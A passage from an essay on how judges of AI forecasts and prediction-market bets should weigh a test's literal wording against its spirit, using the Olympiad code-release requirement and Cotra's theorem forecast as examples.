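The case for discretion is that people write criteria before they know what the systems will be like. A judge who applies the criteria literally then has to enforce incidental requirements, such as the requirement to release code, which has no bearing on whether an AI can solve Olympiad problems. Discretion also helps against loopholes, because a rule that counts empty responses as correct will keep doing so until someone with authority overrules it.

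A judge who departs from a test's wording has to decide whether the requirement being set aside was part of the ability being tested or only a convenient sign of it. The code requirement is easy to classify, and Yudkowsky had objected to it before anyone knew the result. The writing requirement in Cotra's forecast is harder to classify. If her forecast was about AI's ability to discover new mathematics, a badly written proof is enough, and "beaten in spirit" is fair. In a test of general intelligence, the objectors would have the better case, because such a test should cover the ability to explain a result to other people.

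A judge can avoid much of the conflict by interpreting the wording before the result is known, as Christiano did. Traders then get both a correction and a predictable rule. This works only for ambiguities that someone notices early, and nobody seems to have asked Cotra about theorems without papers until AI agents had produced more than a dozen. She could report that the answer was unclear under the exact wording but yes in spirit, whereas a market or a contract has to pay one side.
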